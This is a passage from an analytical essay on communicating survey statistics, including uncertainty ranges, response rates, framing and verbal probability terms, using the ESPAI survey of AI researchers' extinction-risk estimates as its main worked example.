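In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an estimate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but did not reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

Kerr and colleagues found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the warning lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points. No caveat in either of their studies raised trust.

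Fear of losing the reader's trust is therefore a weak reason to leave out a range. But readers may notice that a figure is uncertain without taking in by how much. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people did not perceive significantly less or more uncertainty. The word "estimated" alone did not make a figure seem uncertain.

People also didn't use these caveats to dismiss numbers they disliked. In an experiment on migration figures, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but stating the uncertainty had the same effect on them as on everyone else. The graduates in Ohio reacted differently, perhaps because a migration total doesn't contradict anyone's opinion as directly as a poll showing that most people disagree.

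### What a survey report should disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires researchers to define the population they studied and describe how they drew the sample and contacted or recruited people. Researchers must also state whether the sample was probability-based, meaning that chance decided whom to invite, and disclose the sponsor, the exact questions, the dates and the sample size.

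AI Impacts' own accounts of ESPAI give the venues where the invited researchers had published, the number of invitations and replies, the payment offered and the questions. In 2023 AI Impacts tried to reach every author on its list instead of drawing a random sample, so calculating a margin of error for that round means wrongly assuming that the respondents were a random sample.

Retellings leave out much of this detail. "Half of AI researchers" misstates the population, because the figure was half of those who replied to a survey of recent authors at particular venues. The aeroplane essay by Harris, Raskin and Harari gave a sample of over 700 for a question that 162 people had answered. BroBible's count of "over 1,500" researchers means little without the number who answered. Portfolio did better by passing on the warning that the list probably included too few company staff. Stefkovics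 and Kmetty cite several studies showing that both news media and academics often fall short of disclosure standards.

### Can readers use "10% responded"?

People who want the response rate printed beside the share argue that it lets readers discount the figure for themselves. The experiments give this argument some support. People give more credit to larger samples, graduates pay attention to quality, and a numerical range makes a figure seem less certain but reduces trust only slightly.

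Their opponents reply that most readers can't work out from "10% responded" how much to adjust the result, so they will either ignore the response rate or dismiss the whole result. The unemployment ranges support the first prediction, because people barely responded to the size of the uncertainty. The drop in trust after a verbal warning and the effect of asking about accuracy first support the second. Although "only 10% responded" contains a number, readers still have to guess how far off the share might be, as they do with the verbal warnings.

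Statisticians can't use a response rate to correct a survey result without guessing how the people who didn't respond would have answered. A good reader would therefore be less sure of the 51% but wouldn't replace it with another figure. Multiplying 51% by the 10% response rate gives about 5%, which is the lowest possible share, and it would be a mistake to treat that as the answer.

The experiments mostly measured trust, and a lower rating could come from a reader who now thinks the share is "somewhere between a third and two thirds" or from one who has decided the survey is worthless. Still, the experiments make it doubtful that a response rate alone leads many people to the first conclusion.

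Printing the response rate is still worthwhile, because a few readers can use it to check claims for the rest. Melanie Mitchell could check the aeroplane claim only because AI Impacts had published how many people it invited and how many answered each question.

For everyone else, a journalist could print a range, such as the 41% to 61% that follows from Paul Christiano's estimate of how unevenly researchers reply. The range experiments suggest that readers would accept this without losing much trust. But the estimate could be wrong, and a reader could mistake the range for a margin of error, so the article should state the assumption behind it.

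An experiment could settle part of the dispute. It would show people the 51% figure with a 10% response rate, a 60% response rate, the range or nothing else, then ask what share of all the invited researchers are alarmed and how sure they are of their answer. If the answers were the same for 10% and 60%, people would be ignoring the response rate. If people shown the 10% rate gave estimates near 5%, they would be dismissing the result. If they gave estimates similar to the 60% group's but were less sure of them, the caveat would be working.

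## Giving both halves, and pairing words with numbers

A journalist who wants readers to come away with roughly the right share in mind could try giving both halves, as in "38% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 62% put it lower", or putting a number beside a vague word, as in "many researchers, about 38%".

### Giving both halves

Giving both halves should shrink the framing effect whichever explanation is right. Readers can no longer infer anything from which half the writer chose to mention, and the pleasant and unpleasant words partly offset each other. But readers' judgments may not fall halfway between those the two one-sided versions produce.

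*Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports an experiment on treatment choices. Surgery had a low survival rate during treatment but a high five-year survival rate. Some participants saw survival rates, some saw mortality rates and some saw both. Those who saw survival rates, alone or with mortality rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only mortality rates. The paper suggests that survival rates make people think of a treatment as an opportunity, while mortality rates alone make them focus on the threat of death.

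If newspaper readers behave the same way, "a third are alarmed, two thirds are not" will reassure them about as much as "two thirds are not" alone. One experiment on hypothetical treatments is weak evidence for that, especially because its participants were choosing what to do rather than judging what a group of experts believes.

Risk communication specialists commonly advise giving both halves, but readers may not prefer it. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes focus groups on a statement about a food contaminant. The positive version gave an 80% chance that the most exposed consumers were within the safe level, and the negative version gave a 20% chance that they were above it. No group had a majority that preferred a statement combining the two.

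That result is about what people liked, but a reader can dislike a longer sentence and still understand it better. In the groups, the 80% version left people's sense of the risk mostly unchanged, while the 20% version made them reconsider, and some then thought the risk was higher and others lower. The authority tested only one statement on a small sample, so these findings are hints at most.

The two halves also have to come from the same question. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) appears to give both sides of the 2023 ESPAI survey, reporting that "a majority remains optimistic" while a "non-negligible proportion (37.8% to 51.4%)" gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The majority is probably the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. On the general question, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, so at least 6% of respondents must belong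 to both groups. The word "while" suggests two opposing groups, and 51.4% is itself a majority.

"A third are alarmed, two thirds are not" has a similar fault, because a researcher who gave 5% may well be worried. "Put it at 10% or more" and "put it below 10%" are duller, but every respondent fits exactly one of them.

### Putting a number beside the word

The best evidence for pairing words with numbers comes from research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In its reports, the panel defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%.

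In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and write down the probability they thought each term stood for. Dialogue Earth reports that there were 223 volunteers and that one sentence called it "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would continue to become more frequent. The volunteers' answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had the definitions available.

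Budescu, Por and colleagues later repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. People read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely". When the sentence itself gave the numerical range beside the word, people's answers moved closer to the official meaning and they distinguished the terms more clearly. The pattern was similar across the samples.

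Defining a word elsewhere in a report may fail because readers already have their own definitions. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, literature reviews suggest that a person tends to read a word such as "likely" the same way each time, but that different people read it very differently. One might always take it to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Organisations also define the word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists the official range for "likely" as 66% to 100% at the IPCC, 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% at NATO.

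Budescu (2016) advised the panel to let its authors print a narrower range when the evidence allowed, such as "Likely (65%-75%)". He argued that combining words and numbers would suit both readers who prefer words and readers who prefer numbers, and make the reports easier to understand across languages.

Verma, Howgego and Padma quote two of the panel's authors. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, replying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and that none had raised a serious objection. But people who misread a word don't usually know it. Anna and Ben, the two imaginary readers who take "many researchers" to mean 20% and 60%, would have no reason to object either.

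These results apply most directly to the cut-off in a claim about AI researchers, because the cut-off is a probability. Readers could take "a real chance of extinction" to mean very different probabilities, and *Verbal probabilities* notes that a hazard's severity or memorability has a particularly strong effect on how people read ambiguous terms. A writer who uses such a phrase should print the 10% beside it.

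The evidence applies to the share of researchers only by analogy. Haigh and colleagues found that readers take "many scientists" to mean about 59%, so adding "38%" would lower the average reader's estimate by about 21 points. But once the exact figure is there, "many" shows only that the writer considers 38% a lot. "Many researchers (38%)" and "only some researchers (38%)" are equally precise but slanted in opposite directions. Phrases such as "almost four in ten (38%)" or "about half (51%)" avoid this problem because they describe the size without judging it.

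### Is a true but selective wording honest?

Suppose that a campaigner writes "many AI researchers fear catastrophe", and a critic calls this misleading because the share was 38%. The campaigner could answer with a short argument:

1. A true sentence does not deceive.
2. Every wording in dispute is true.
3. So none of these wordings deceives.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because several of the usual wordings are false or true only on a generous reading. "Most are not worried" describes a feeling, but the respondents gave a number. "Half of AI researchers" refers to half of those who replied. Even "many" is true of 38% only if it means a large number of people, or if the reader expected fewer.

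The first premise is false because a true sentence can predictably create a false belief. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making* describes a study in which patients chose between two equally effective medicines. Of these patients, 57% chose the one whose benefit was stated in relative terms, and 15% chose the one whose benefit was stated in absolute terms. For example, a drug that cuts deaths from two in 100 to one in 100 halves the risk in relative terms and lowers it by one percentage point in absolute terms. A seller who prints "halves the risk" so that patients will think the drug is better than an equally good rival is deceiving them, even though the sentence is true.

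The same goes for implicatures, as when someone who knows that every researcher is alarmed writes that "some" are. The campaigner could adopt a weaker premise, that a true sentence deceives only if the writer expects it to create a false belief. That is reasonable, but as a defense it applies only to writers who don't know how readers interpret "many".

Writers can't be responsible for every inference, since one reader took "scientists say" to mean 2% of scientists and another took it to mean all of them. A fair standard would hold writers responsible for a false belief if they could foresee it in most readers and easily prevent it. Campaigners can apply this standard by asking whether they would print the inference itself. Few would print "about 59% of researchers are alarmed" above a survey that found 38%, and they could easily prevent that belief by adding "38%" to the sentence.

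#### The communicator's defence

A campaigner could accept all of this and still defend strong wording. Every wording steers readers somewhere, since even a bare percentage draws attention to the group it counts. The campaigner could argue that writers should therefore steer readers towards taking a serious danger seriously, and word an important warning as strongly as accuracy allows.

Medicine offers some support. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* describes a study of flu vaccination in patients with respiratory and heart disease. Some read that 60% of people will not get a sore arm, and others read that 40% will. Three days later, those who read the positive version reported fewer side effects and had missed less work. Few people would call a doctor dishonest for choosing the wording that leaves patients feeling better.

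Strong wording can also convey an expert's view more accurately than a number alone. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and considers that absurdly high. A headline that made 10% seem small would misrepresent his view.

But someone who thinks the fear is exaggerated can use the same defence. An executive who believes that panic about AI will delay new medicines also has an important message, and could put it most strongly as "most are not worried". That phrase isn't accurate, but it is easy to find one that is. In the 2024 answers, 26% of researchers gave catastrophe at least a 25% chance, so the executive can write that "three in four AI researchers put the risk below 25%" while the campaigner writes that "one in four put it at 25% or more".

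The campaigner may reply that the two cases differ because ignoring a real danger of extinction would be far worse than worrying too much. But readers want the researchers' opinion on how real the danger is. A campaigner who words the evidence to fit their own view of the danger is asking readers to trust that view while appearing to report what researchers think.

The vaccine example doesn't remove this difficulty, because the doctor and patient both want the patient's arm not to hurt, while readers of AI news don't agree on what outcome they want.

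No wording is neutral, but some steer readers much less than others. A sentence that gives both halves and the cut-off leaves the writer little to choose except which half comes first. A campaigner can then argue openly from the stakes, for instance that a 10% chance of losing everyone is intolerable, and readers can judge that argument.

### One result in three lengths

The 2024 round of ESPAI is a good test because its result is close to an even split. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10% or more. That gives the share and the cut-off but omits the other half and the response rate. AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 round, in which "a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more", left out the same two things, although "participants" at least showed that the figure covered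 only people who took part.

In 2024 the cut-off and the response rate were both about 10%, which invites confusion. The versions below therefore write the cut-off as a percentage and the response rate as "one in ten". A headline could read:

> 51% in survey of AI researchers put risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, 49% lower; one in ten replied

This wording is long for a headline, and it still leaves out what "catastrophe" covers and when the researchers answered. It also looks like an election result, so readers may imagine two opposing camps, although researchers who answered 9% and 10% hardly disagree and still fall on different sides of the cutoff.

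A single sentence has room for the outcome and the date:

> About one in ten of the AI researchers invited to a December 2024 survey replied. Of those who gave an estimate, 51% put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10% or more, and 49% put it lower.

Readers still can't tell how far the answers lay from the cut-off, or who counted as an AI researcher. They also have to guess what the low response rate does to the 51%. A short paragraph has room for more on all three:

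In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts asked people who had published at six leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About one in ten replied. Of the 1,489 who gave an estimate, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and about half of that group put it at 25% or more. The other 49% put it below 10%. If researchers who put the chance at 10% or more were one and a half times as likely to reply as the others, their share of everyone invited would be about 41%. If they were two thirds as likely, it would be about 61%.

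Even this leaves out how far below 10% the lower answers were. It also leaves out that respondents answered three different versions of the question, one of which covered only the next 100 years. It omits two limits of the survey, which probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies and whose answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. A reader could also mistake the estimates for measurements.

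The paragraph also omits what the researchers wanted done. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents favoured more research on AI safety.
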